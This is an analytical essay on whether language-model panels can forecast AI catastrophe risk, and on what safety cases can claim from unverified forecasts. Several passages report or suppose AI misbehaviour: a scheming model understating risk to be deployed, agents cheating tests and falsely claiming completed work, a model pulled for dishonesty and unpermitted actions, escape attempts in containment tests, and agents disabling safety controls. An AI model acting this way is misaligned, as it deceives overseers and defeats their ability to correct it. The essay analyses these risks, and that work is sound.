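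Agreement among forecasters is stronger evidence when they would be less likely to agree if they were wrong. Suppose a forecaster is twice as likely to give a risk of 1 in 1,000 when that figure is right as when the true risk is 1 in 100. If ten independent forecasters all give that figure, the odds in its favour rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, but if the ten are copies that always give the same answer, the odds only double.

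## Language models as substitutes for expert panels

Engineers have long had to estimate the probabilities of accidents they have never observed, and they have usually asked panels of experts. Outcomes seldom show whether a panel was right, so organisers rely on careful procedures for collecting and combining the answers. Researchers have tried the same procedures with language models in place of the experts. These panels cost very little, but users still need evidence that the estimates are accurate.

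### How expert panels work

Researchers at RAND developed the *Delphi method* in the 1950s. Each expert reads the same briefing and, without consulting the others, gives an estimate with written reasons. A facilitator then circulates a summary of the answers without names, and the experts revise their estimates. The rounds continue until the estimates converge. Because the answers are anonymous, a famous expert can sway the others only through the reasons they give.

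Murray and colleagues use a variant for their models of cyberattacks that has two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts don't have to agree, because the organisers combine the second-round estimates mathematically.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to give better experts more weight. The organisers add *seed questions*, whose answers they know but the experts do not. For every quantity, an expert gives three figures, which the true value should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall below the lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle intervals, and 5% above the highest figure. Let *p*ᵢ be these expected shares and *s*ᵢ the shares observed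 over *N* seed questions. The mismatch is

*D* = 2*N* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ),

and the expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance.

Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. The first expert's four intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values, which gives a *D* of 0.9 and a calibration score of about 0.83. The second expert's ranges are too narrow, and the intervals contain 3, 2, 2 and 3, which gives a *D* of 15 and a score of about 0.002. Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a second score that is higher for narrower ranges. The second score usually varies only a few-fold within a panel, so it can't make up for a calibration score 400 times lower.

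Seed questions are a kind of proxy question. Cooke's weights therefore help only if experts who do well on the seed questions also do well on the questions nobody can check.

### Why risk models need so many estimates

Attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often hide successful attacks, so many of the numbers in a model of cyber risk have to come from judgement. For Murray and colleagues' model of ransomware attacks on small companies, experts had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI capability, which made 50 estimates per expert in each round. They had to give a range and reasons for every estimate. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

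Lorenz and Fritz write that a typical three-round Delphi study takes three to four months and uses experts who may charge several hundred dollars an hour. A US assessment of five nuclear plants, published in 1990, involved several hundred experts over several years. An AI developer may replace a model before such a panel finishes estimating the model's risks.

Dividing a risk into steps makes each question easier, but it can introduce errors. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts may picture different methods of attack when they estimate different steps, so the combined result may not describe any coherent attack. Errors also compound when the estimates are multiplied. If each of four factors is 30% too low, their product is 76% too low. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post about this work, guessed that asking cybersecurity experts directly about the final outcome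 would give better estimates.

Some panels estimate the chance of a catastrophe directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* collected forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance per year of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people. That estimate rose to 1.5% if language models reached several specified abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

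### A panel made of language models

Lorenz and Fritz gave every role in a Delphi panel to a language model. Five copies of one model served as the experts, each with a different *persona*, a short description of an invented professional. The cybersecurity panel had a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each copy read the evidence and gave an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons. Another copy, acting as the mediator, summarised the answers without attributing them, and the panellists could then revise their estimates. The panel's final figure was the mean, or the median for skewed quantities.

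Repeating a human study of ransomware in this way took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Claude Opus 4.1. At that price, analysts can also rerun a panel with some evidence removed or a question reworded to see what its estimates depend on.

Lorenz and Fritz consider a panel reliable only if it is accurate and calibrated on proxy questions and its estimates respond appropriately to evidence. They treat sound reasoning and agreement with human experts as further support, but they do not disqualify a panel for disagreeing with the experts, because the experts may be wrong.

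### Predicting benchmark scores

The proxy questions concerned three cybersecurity benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI agents. Lorenz and Fritz hid one published success rate, showed the panel the remaining rates with descriptions of the agents, and asked for the missing figure. They tested five models, including two from leading companies:

| | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
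|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true rates, GPT-5.1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Correlation with true rates, Opus 4.1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Mean error, GPT-5.1 (percentage points) | 5.7 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Mean error, Opus 4.1 (percentage points) | 6.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Mean error from guessing the average of the other rates | 12.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 |

The panels did much better than guessing the average, and the models' memory of the Cybench rates doesn't seem to explain why. When Lorenz and Fritz asked the two models to recall those rates without any other information, the errors were about three to four times as large as the panels' errors.

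Pooling easy and hard tasks inflated the panels' correlations on BountyBench, which scores each agent separately on finding, exploiting and repairing software flaws. The agents found at most 12.5% of the flaws, but some repaired 90%. Predicting that every agent will get the average score for the type of task is therefore enough to produce a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type of task, the panels' correlation averaged only 0.71.

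The panellists' plausible ranges were much less reliable than their central estimates. The ranges contained the true rate only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated intervals. If the ranges are too narrow, a risk model that uses them to estimate the chance of very large losses will understate that chance, even when every central estimate is right.

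To test whether the panels responded to evidence, Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, leaving only the numbers. The correlation within each type of task fell to 0.30 on BountyBench, −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Negative correlations are unsurprising because hiding a high rate lowers the average of the others, so a panel that guesses near that average will guess lowest for the best agents. Restoring all the information raised the correlations to 0.97 on Cybench and 0.92 on CyberGym. Most of the improvement came from the agents' names, and a description of the benchmark added very little.

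### Interpolation and extrapolation

The panels' reasons suggest that they used the names to interpolate between known scores. One panellist estimated 30% for GPT-4o, reasoning that it was probably weaker than an agent that had scored 38% but clearly stronger than one that had scored 22.5%. Such estimates require knowledge of AI models, and a panel without it would fail the test. But a panel estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe has no known rates for similar catastrophes to interpolate between.

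The test did require extrapolation in one case. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the best agent on CyberGym, the panel had to estimate a rate higher than any it could see. Its estimate for that agent was further from the actual rate than any other on that benchmark. A single agent is weak evidence, but estimating the risk of catastrophe requires extrapolating much further.

The proxy questions also provide almost no evidence about accuracy on small probabilities. The AI forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1 in 1,000 chance and the sceptic gives it 1 in 100, a difference of only 0.9 percentage points. The biosecurity experts' estimate rose by 1.2 points. Both changes are far smaller than the panels' mean error of about five points. Errors might be smaller near zero, but these benchmarks could hardly show it, because BountyBench and Cybench have 40 tasks each and a single success changes an agent's rate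 by 2.5 points.

The benchmark tests also used only one round of estimates. They are evidence that a language model with several personas can estimate this kind of score, but not that a mediator and a second round improve the estimates.

Proxy questions could resemble the real ones more closely. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a risk model against *uplift studies*, in which researchers measure how much better novices perform a task with an AI model's help. Predicting the result before such a study begins would test a panel's judgement about one step of an attack. However, researchers can't run these studies on a government's best hackers or on an AI model that doesn't exist yet.

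### Comparisons with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies of human experts. The first was a two-hour online workshop from *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). Cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that a criminal group could create working malware with the help of a language model, given the hardest test task the model could solve. The organisers told them that the chance without AI was 25%. The experts had 15 minutes for each of five tasks, and seven completed all five.

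The organisers had divided the experts into two groups with the same information. According to Lorenz and Fritz, the groups' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the nearer group's by 5.0 points and Opus 4.1's by 12.8, so both language-model panels were closer to one human group than the human groups were to each other. But when human experts disagree this much, a wide range of answers would agree with at least one group.

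The second study was the ransomware model for which nine experts had made estimates. The language models matched the human medians well on probabilities but not on numbers of attackers or attacks. For an AI model able to solve the hardest test tasks, the final medians were:

| | Criminal groups | Attempts per group per year | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
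| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

Multiplying medians gives only a rough total, but the choice of language model changes that total by a factor of nearly 19. The panels' reasons did not explain the gap. Both included limits on the number of attacks, such as law enforcement, but the panels differed on how much growth those limits would allow.

The same study showed how a second round can make an estimate worse. The briefing said that 30% of victims paid a ransom and that those who did paid $550,000 on average. The question was meant to be about the $550,000, but four of the five panellists in each language-model panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. One Opus 4.1 panellist read the question as intended and estimated $575,000. After the mediator's summary showed this was far above the other estimates, the panellist lowered it to $275,000.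 Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the models' reasoning. They reworded the question, and every panellist then started within 6% of $550,000.

Human experts also misread questions, and Murray and colleagues excluded two experts' answers from the malware workshop for that reason. But five copies of one model are more likely to misread a question in the same way, and giving them different personas does little to prevent this. In the first round of the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the second round, personas differed by only 0.5 points, but models still differed by 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round spread and from disagreement between models, not from the final spread within a panel.

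### Sea level in 2300

In the third study, from 2019, 22 specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea level by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. Its organisers used Cooke's method, but Lorenz and Fritz gave all the specialists equal weight when they compared the language models with 14 of them. The published results may have been in the models' training data, which should have made agreement easier.

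Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the language models stayed close to the specialists at short horizons and diverged at long ones. Under high warming, however, the gap was large even at the shortest horizon, 2050, for which both language-model medians were about 65 millimetres and the specialists' median was 120. By 2300, the median from Opus 4.1 was 2.6 times the one from GPT-5.1. Nobody knows yet which panel is most accurate.

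Lorenz and Fritz then gave GPT-5.1 measurements made after the original study. Over a few years, each ice sheet had added only 0.1 or 0.2 millimetres more to sea level than the earlier trend implied. The panel lowered its medians by 11% to 28%, and its figure for 2300 under high warming fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. A downward revision is reasonable if the panel's earlier forecasts assumed faster melting, but it is unclear whether a few years of measurements justify lowering a forecast for 2300 by 237 millimetres. Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that the size of the revision was right. A panel can therefore pass a test of sensitivity to evidence by revising its forecasts in the right direction, even if the revision is much too large.

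### Language-model estimates in cyber-risk models

Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI built nine cyberattack models. The models start from estimates of the risk without AI, based on past data and expert review. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as five invented experts, then estimated how AI would change the factors in each model. It made only one round of estimates because a second round had not noticeably improved them in early trials.

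Murray and colleagues could compare these estimates with human ones only for ransomware attacks on small companies. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and always within 15%. Its estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower than the experts'. These gaps compounded, and the experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the language model's. The human estimates also became more uncertain as the assumed AI became more capable, while the language model's showed no such pattern. Murray and colleagues accept that their totals for the other eight types of attack may be too low.

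In two of the nine models, today's AI appeared to reduce the risk. The language model's reasons included the possibility that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. For quantities such as damage, they calculate the mean as

(lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) / 6.

Suppose the best guess for damage without AI is $10 million, with a range of $5 million to $100 million, which gives a mean of $24 million. If the language model raises the best guess to $12 million but gives a range of only $8 million to $20 million, the mean falls to $13 million. The estimated risk nearly halves, even though the language model's best guess is that attacks will do more damage.

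Murray and colleagues relied on one expert to catch implausible estimates. They had tested this kind of review once, by secretly changing three of the twelve probabilities they sent to an expert, along with the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. That is encouraging, but a reviewer who catches only 37% of such errors would still catch all three about 5% of the time. The test also used estimates of risk without AI, for which reviewers can draw on past cases.

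### An estimator built from the technology it assesses

The circularity that Jackson and colleagues object to could distort a language model's estimates of AI risk in at least two ways.

Language models on a panel may all make the same honest mistake, such as overlooking a way that AI could cause harm because their training texts contain little about it. Jackson and colleagues cite research in which language models' estimates were biased towards well-documented situations. Human experts can overlook the same danger, but they may know about unpublished incidents or have first-hand experience of similar failures.

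The other is strategic. As AI systems become more capable, they may recognise when they are estimating the risk from systems like themselves. A scheming model could then understate the risk to make deployment more likely. Accurate answers to proxy questions would be poor evidence against this, because the model could predict every benchmark score honestly and lie only about the catastrophe. The low estimates of cyber risk do err in the direction that would make AI look safer, but they are not evidence of such behaviour, since ordinary caution about large numbers would also explain them.

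Jackson and colleagues think language-model estimates may still be useful despite these problems, because human experts are scarce and expensive. They recommend combining the estimates with human oversight and other methods. They add that policymakers may trust a human panel more even if a language model forecasts just as well.

Evaluators could check for favouritism by changing the name in the evidence, as Lorenz and Fritz did with the benchmarks. They could give a model the same test results twice, labelled once as its own successor's and once as those of a rival company's model, and compare its risk estimates. A lower estimate for the successor would be a warning sign. Equal estimates would be less informative, because a model could understate the risk from all AI systems by the same amount.

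## What a safety case can claim from an unverified forecast

A developer usually puts an AI forecaster's estimate into a safety case to decide whether to release a system. That decision affects which outcomes anyone will see. If the developer releases only the systems that are forecast to be safe, nobody finds out whether the withheld systems were dangerous.

### How decisions hide outcomes

Machine-learning researchers use the term *selective labels* for the problem that arises when a decision determines which outcomes, or "labels", are recorded. A judge who refuses bail because she expects the defendant to commit a crime never learns whether he would have done so. In a related problem, *performative prediction*, the forecast changes the outcome, as when a dam operator responds to a flood forecast by emptying part of the reservoir. Both problems violate conditions that weather forecasters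 rely on to learn from outcomes.

The invented cases below contain both. A company asks a forecaster how likely each of 100 systems is to cause a serious incident in its first year, and then acts on the answers:

| Forecast | Systems | Decision | Incidents forecast | Incidents if released as planned | Incidents observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | Release as planned | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 20% | 20 | Release with extra monitoring | 4 | 10 | 2 |
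| 60% | 20 | Do not release | 12 | 4 | None possible |

The forecasts for the 60 low-risk systems were right. Of the 20 systems with a 20% forecast, ten would have caused an incident without the extra monitoring, so the forecast was much too low. But the monitoring prevented eight of those incidents, so the forecast looks twice as high as it should have been. A company that trusted this record might drop the monitoring and have ten incidents among the next 20 such systems. The 60% forecasts were three times too high and kept 16 harmless systems off the market, but no outcome will reveal the mistake because those systems were never released. Across the 80 systems that were released, the forecaster predicted seven incidents and five occurred, so the forecaster looks slightly too cautious.

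A company that releases the systems with the lowest forecasts also tends to release those whose risk the forecaster has underestimated. Suppose every system has a 10% chance of an incident, and the forecaster gives 5% for half of them and 15% for the rest. The forecasts are right on average, but a company that releases only systems with forecasts below 10% will have twice as many incidents as it expected.

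In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Withholding it may well have been right, but nobody can count the decision as a successful forecast, because the public never used the model and so there is no outcome to check.

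Forecasters can reduce the problem by giving a separate probability for each decision the company might make, so that the outcome tests the forecast for the decision it did make. For minor failures, a company could also choose at random which systems get extra monitoring and compare the results, but it could not justify this when the possible failure is a catastrophe. A contained test is safer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one in which teams of the company's strongest models try to escape their isolated test environments and reach the internet. The results show whether the containment holds against those models, but not what the models would do with the access users will give them.

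### The argument from undetected errors

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have made the most detailed argument against relying on such assessments. They argue that the plan to have AI agents help assess their successors could fail even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone.

Their argument starts from the fact that the developer needs to know whether a more capable AI would act harmfully if it had the chance, but nobody can measure this directly. To observe it, the developer would have to give the AI a real chance to cause serious harm.

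Researchers therefore measure proxies. They test whether the AI answers honestly, examine its internal activity, and practise their methods on weaker models trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much these results reveal about the AI's behaviour after release. Bowkis and colleagues class this judgement among "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travelled through an invisible aether. Physicists abandoned the idea only after experiments and a new theory forced them to.

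Training can make the remaining mistakes harder to find, because it rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, of which reviewers can spot 80. If training removes 90% of the errors they can spot and none of the others, 28 remain, and reviewers will miss 20 of those. Reviewers now miss 71% of the errors instead of 20%, so their approval of a particular result is less reassuring than the lower number of errors suggests. Agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the test to the model being tested.

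There is some evidence that agents present failed work as success. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The testers could recognise these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible, whereas an open research question has no known answer to check against. But Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, so their claim that errors will become harder to catch is a prediction.

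Even a sound study's conclusions are somewhat uncertain, and the studies may share the same weakness. The agents that produce them have the same training, the reviewers have similar biases, and the experiments often depend on the same assumptions. An assessor who treats the studies as independent will be too confident.

In most sciences, later experiments expose an overly optimistic assessment. In AI safety, such an assessment could lead the developer to release a dangerous AI before anyone finds the mistake. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the Institute, compares the difficulty to testing a drug. Giving the drug to patients is informative but could kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not predict its effect on people. Developers who want a more profitable AI have options in between. They can let it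 trade with imaginary money, then with real money, and learn from losses they can afford. According to the note, safety research probably has no comparable intermediate step.

The plan also lets errors accumulate, because each agent helps to assess the next. If each of ten successive assessments had a 95% chance of being right, and nobody corrected the mistakes, the chance that all ten were right would be about 60%. Bowkis and colleagues show that the whole failure could happen without any deception, but they do not estimate its probability, which depends largely on how many errors escape review and how closely the evidence is correlated.

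### Ten favourable studies

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate correlated evidence with ten research papers that all support the safety of a new agent but may depend on the same mistaken theory of how such agents behave. They give no numbers, but a simple calculation shows how much the shared theory could matter.

Suppose the system is as likely to be dangerous as safe. Each study has a 0.8 chance of a favourable result if the system is safe and a 0.4 chance if it is dangerous. If the studies are independent, each favourable result doubles the odds of safety, and ten favourable results reduce the chance of danger to about 0.1%.

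Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the studies share a flaw that makes all of them favourable whether or not the system is safe. The chance of ten favourable results is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8¹⁰ = 0.197 if the system is safe

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ = 0.100 if it is dangerous.

The chance of danger is therefore 0.100/(0.100 + 0.197), or about 34%. The same calculation for other numbers of studies gives:

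| Favourable studies, with none unfavourable | Chance of danger if independent | Chance of danger with a possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 36% |
| 4 | 6% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 34% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 48% |

After the fourth study, each additional favourable result raises the estimated chance that the system is dangerous. Even a safe system would get ten favourable results out of ten only 11% of the time, so a perfect record raises the chance that the studies share a flaw from 10% to 67%. If they do, their results provide no information about the system. Eight favourable results and two unfavourable ones would be more reassuring, because they would rule out this flaw and leave a 3.4% chance of danger.

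These results depend on the invented figures, and a real flaw might affect only some of the studies. They still show why an assessor should ask what shared flaw could make every study favourable. To reduce the chance of danger to 1% with ten favourable studies, the assessor would have to be about 99.9% sure that the studies had no such flaw.

Using different assumptions helps more than adding studies. If the ten studies came in two groups of five, and each group had an independent 10% chance of a flaw, ten favourable results would leave a 7% chance of danger. With five groups of two, the figure would be 0.6%. But it is hard to know whether the groups are independent. Bowkis and colleagues warn that dependencies can exist among groups of studies even when no two of them appear related. Dependencies can also arise suddenly. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every study that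 assumed it couldn't do this becomes unreliable at the same time.

### Work that people can check

Some researchers hope that agents will learn to judge safety well by training on similar tasks with known answers. A developer might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it also learns to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Bowkis and colleagues reply that such training is only as good as the tests. If the tests do not measure honesty, an agent could predict their results perfectly and still be unable to design a better one. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about differences between training conditions and real use, because developers can keep training the agent on data from its work.

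Evaluators could use completed research to test whether the training has worked. They could give the agent the early notes and code from a project that finished after the agent's training data ended, then compare its conclusions with those people eventually reached. Like any hindcast, this test could leak the answer. It also suffers from selective labels, because researchers complete projects whose results they can judge, so the hardest questions are likely to be missing.

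Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing agents on sets of related events to measure whether they can combine correlated evidence. A forecaster who gives each of two banks a 10% chance of failing, and treats the failures as independent, would put the chance of both failing at 1%. If both banks depend on the same borrower, the right figure might be 8%. Many such questions resolve within a year. In a different test, one team would hide errors in a collection of papers and a team of reviewers would try to find them. If the reviewers found 90 of 100 hidden errors, the developer could estimate how well they find that kind of error, but not the kinds that nobody thought to hide.

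In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic about work that people can check by experiment or with formal methods such as mathematical proof. He thinks much safety research resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate because people have to rely mainly on thinking about it. But AI agents could first do a great deal of experimental work on detecting deception and improving human oversight, and the results could help people evaluate the conceptual work later.

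Part of this disagreement is about how far experimental results can support a final assessment. Researchers may correctly find that a model lied in 2% of trials, but someone still has to decide what that implies about a more capable model in a new situation. Carlsmith also notes that people judge a colleague's research partly by how the colleague produced it. They often have good reason to believe that the colleague was honestly trying to do it well, and such evidence is harder to get for an AI.

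Another option is to split the assessment into smaller questions. In a *debate*, for instance, two AI agents argue for opposing answers, and a person may need to judge only the one step on which they disagree. Bowkis and colleagues think this could make individual judgements easier, but existing methods do not provide a way to recombine answers whose errors are correlated. They also propose that an agent could replace a large body of research with a few new studies that contain most of its information. People would have fewer studies to check, but the new studies might rely on the same false assumption as all the original research.

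A commenter on the Institute note argues that AI progress has been fast but continuous. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, experience with one should help to predict how the next will behave. The plan to have agents assess their successors also depends on this being true. Small steps would help less if a slightly more capable model became able to recognise when researchers were testing it, because its behaviour in tests could then change suddenly.

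### When the safety argument is wrong

An estimate of 1 in 1,000 assumes that the argument behind it is correct. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed adding the chance that it isn't:

risk = P(argument is sound) × risk if sound + P(argument is faulty) × risk if faulty.

Suppose the AI forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, there is a 5% chance that its argument is faulty, and the risk would be 10% in that case. The overall risk is

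0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00595,

or about 6 in 1,000. The faulty-argument term contributes 84% of the total. If the forecaster lowered its estimate to one in a million without making its argument any more reliable, the overall risk would still be about 5 in 1,000. The sum has the same form as the earlier calculation of whether a catastrophe question belongs with questions about dams and banks, but it covers every kind of fault, including a wrong theory, an omitted danger or a mistake in arithmetic.

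A company with a risk limit of 1 in 300 would need to reduce the chance of a faulty argument from 5% to below about 2.4%. To meet the limit of one in ten million in Buhl and colleagues' example, that chance would have to be below one in a million, even if a sound argument implied no risk. The 10% risk assumed if the argument is faulty is also a judgement, and it should be the risk the company would estimate if it had never seen the argument.

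Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to estimate how much confidence an argument deserves. They compare this to deciding how much to trust a weather forecaster, except that a safety case has no track record, so the assessor has to estimate confidence in each part of the argument and combine the estimates.

Barrett and colleagues applied this approach to part of a safety case that an AI system lacked the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. The part had only seven components, and all of them had to hold. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, an assessor needed about 99.3% confidence in each:

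0.993⁷ = 0.95.

If a complete case had 70 such components, the required confidence in each would be 99.93%. Barrett and colleagues think these levels would be very hard to reach, particularly for components that are themselves forecasts. Confidence could be higher if several different arguments supported the same claim. Two independent arguments, each with a 10% chance of being faulty, would both be faulty only 1% of the time. If they shared an assumption, the chance that both were faulty could be close to 10%.

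Developers can also make a weaker claim, such as "the chance of more than $1 billion in damage is at most 2%" instead of "this system poses no cyber risk," which is hard to support. An assessor may have more confidence in the weaker claim because it allows for some harm, but a regulator must then decide whether a 2% chance is acceptable.

### What each use requires

A forecast that is too unreliable to prove a system safe may still be useful. Jackson and colleagues argue that the quality of a risk model cannot be judged separately from its purpose. The table orders five uses roughly by how much evidence they need:

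| Use of the forecast | Claim in the safety case | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding weak points | This part of the system needs a closer look | People can inspect the part themselves |
| Raising an alarm | The company should stop and investigate | Trouble is more common after high forecasts, and false alarms are affordable |
| Ranking options | Option A is safer than option B | Errors affect both options about equally |
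| Setting a conservative bound | The risk is probably no higher than this | A wide search for dangers, and an allowance for a faulty argument |
| Certifying safety | The risk is below the limit | Outcomes or knowledge of the design that can exclude a risk above the limit |

A forecaster can find a weak point without giving an accurate probability. If it identifies a power station's password-reset system as the easiest way in, an engineer can inspect that system. Analysts can also vary each number in a risk model and see how much the total changes. Jackson and colleagues note that if large changes to one number barely affect the total, errors in it matter less, so people can concentrate on the others.

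A company can act on an alarm without much trust in the forecaster. Suppose an investigation is worthwhile whenever the chance of a catastrophe exceeds 1 in 1,000, and the forecaster puts it at 5%. Even if the company thinks there is only a 10% chance that the forecaster is right, and assumes there is no danger otherwise, the risk is 0.1 × 0.05, or 1 in 200, which is high enough to justify investigating.

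A reassuring forecast requires far more trust than an alarming one. Suppose the company fears a 5% risk and the forecaster says 1 in 10,000. If the company is 90% sure that the forecaster is right, the risk is still about 1 in 200, nearly all of it from the chance that the forecaster is wrong. The company would have to be more than 98% sure before it could skip the investigation. A forecaster can therefore be good enough to justify adding a precaution but not removing one, and the absence of an alarm should not count as proof of safety.

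A forecast can rank safeguards correctly even if its risk estimates are inaccurate. If a forecaster puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 with one safeguard and 1 in 500 with another, and both figures are ten times too low, the risk with the first safeguard is still half the risk with the second. But the ranking could be wrong if the forecaster has overlooked an attack that only the second safeguard stops. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing several risk models with different assumptions. If the models disagree about the amount of damage but rank the safeguards in the same order, that supports the ranking.

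A conservative bound must also allow for dangers that the forecaster has not considered. Jackson and colleagues report a concern from their workshop that many current risk models may provide only lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. Such a model can help a company choose between safeguards, but adding up its scenarios won't show that the total risk is acceptable. A company also can't just use the top of an AI panel's range, since the ranges that Lorenz and Fritz tested often missed the true value. It would do better to combine the highest credible forecast with test results and the faulty-argument formula, and proceed only if the resulting figure is acceptable.

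Certifying that risk is below a limit is much harder. By the rule of three, it would take about 900 independent system-years without a catastrophe to show that a yearly risk is below 1 in 300. Without that record, the developer needs evidence from the system's design that would rule out a higher risk even if the forecast were wrong. The developer can use an unverified forecast to help find such evidence, but not as a substitute for it.

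### Gathering evidence without a catastrophe

Developers can observe some outcomes by increasing access in stages. OpenAI moves from research to use by its own employees and then to public release, with a safety review before each advance. In July 2026, limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that earlier tests had missed.

A forecast made before each stage of deployment can be scored afterwards. Suppose a forecaster predicts one unauthorised action per 10,000 tasks during internal use, and employees then give the model 50,000 tasks. About five such actions would support the forecast. If monitors find 20, the predicted rate was probably about four times too low, and the company should find out why before relying on the forecaster's estimate for public release.

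Results from one stage may still be a poor guide to the next. OpenAI says it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring during research, and more on the model's alignment as access widens. A clean record inside an isolated environment may therefore show that the isolation works, but not how the model would behave outside it. Employees are also unlikely to attack their own company's systems in all the ways criminals might.

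Near misses can provide more data than accidents. Suppose that ten times a year an AI agent disables a safety control but someone restores it in time, and that each such event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe. The yearly risk from this cause is about 1 in 100. If new safeguards reduce near misses from ten to two a year, the estimated risk falls to 1 in 500. The company can count the near misses, but the 1 in 1,000 figure is still an unverified forecast. Investigators can test only parts of it, such as how often a backup alarm works.

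Jackson and colleagues say that near misses involving AI are not well documented. Companies may hesitate to report them because they fear legal liability or damage to their reputation. Workshop participants suggested legal protection for good-faith reports and pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because airlines were reluctant to share data directly with their regulator. Even with better reporting, an increase in recorded near misses could mean that the danger had grown or that people had become more willing to report near misses.

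Developers should log each forecast before making a decision. A useful entry would include the exact question, the probability under each possible decision, the version of the forecaster, the evidence it had and the assumptions it made. Jackson and colleagues recommend tracking the assumptions behind every number in a risk model, so that analysts know which numbers to change when an assumption fails. A new attack method or a much more capable model should prompt an update, even if the next scheduled review is months away.

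Logs are more credible if nobody can change them later. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends storing records of its agents' activity in a form that can't be edited. Developers could store forecasts the same way.

An independent reviewer can look for dangers and assumptions that the developer missed. Barrett and colleagues recommend explicitly asking outside reviewers to find flaws in the safety case. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted developers to produce the basic risk models and outsiders to challenge them with independent information. They also warned against organisations auditing developers to which they sell other services. Reviewers who use the same AI forecaster as the developer may repeat its mistakes, even if the two organisations have no financial connection.

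Review can become a formality, and Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm a decision already made. They criticise much of the work on AI safety cases for concentrating on evidence gathered just before release. Aircraft makers base their safety claims on engineering decisions made throughout development as well as on test flights. An AI developer that followed this approach would record what it forecast before training, what it changed in response and what it learned after release.

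### Requirements in 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make such cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

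*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI wants several senior managers to review each safety case, and that any one of them could veto the training run. The managers responsible for a run would also be accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews, and training would pause automatically if nobody responded to an urgent safety alert in time. But having several vetoes would add little protection if all the reviewers relied on the same AI-written summary and it omitted a serious flaw.

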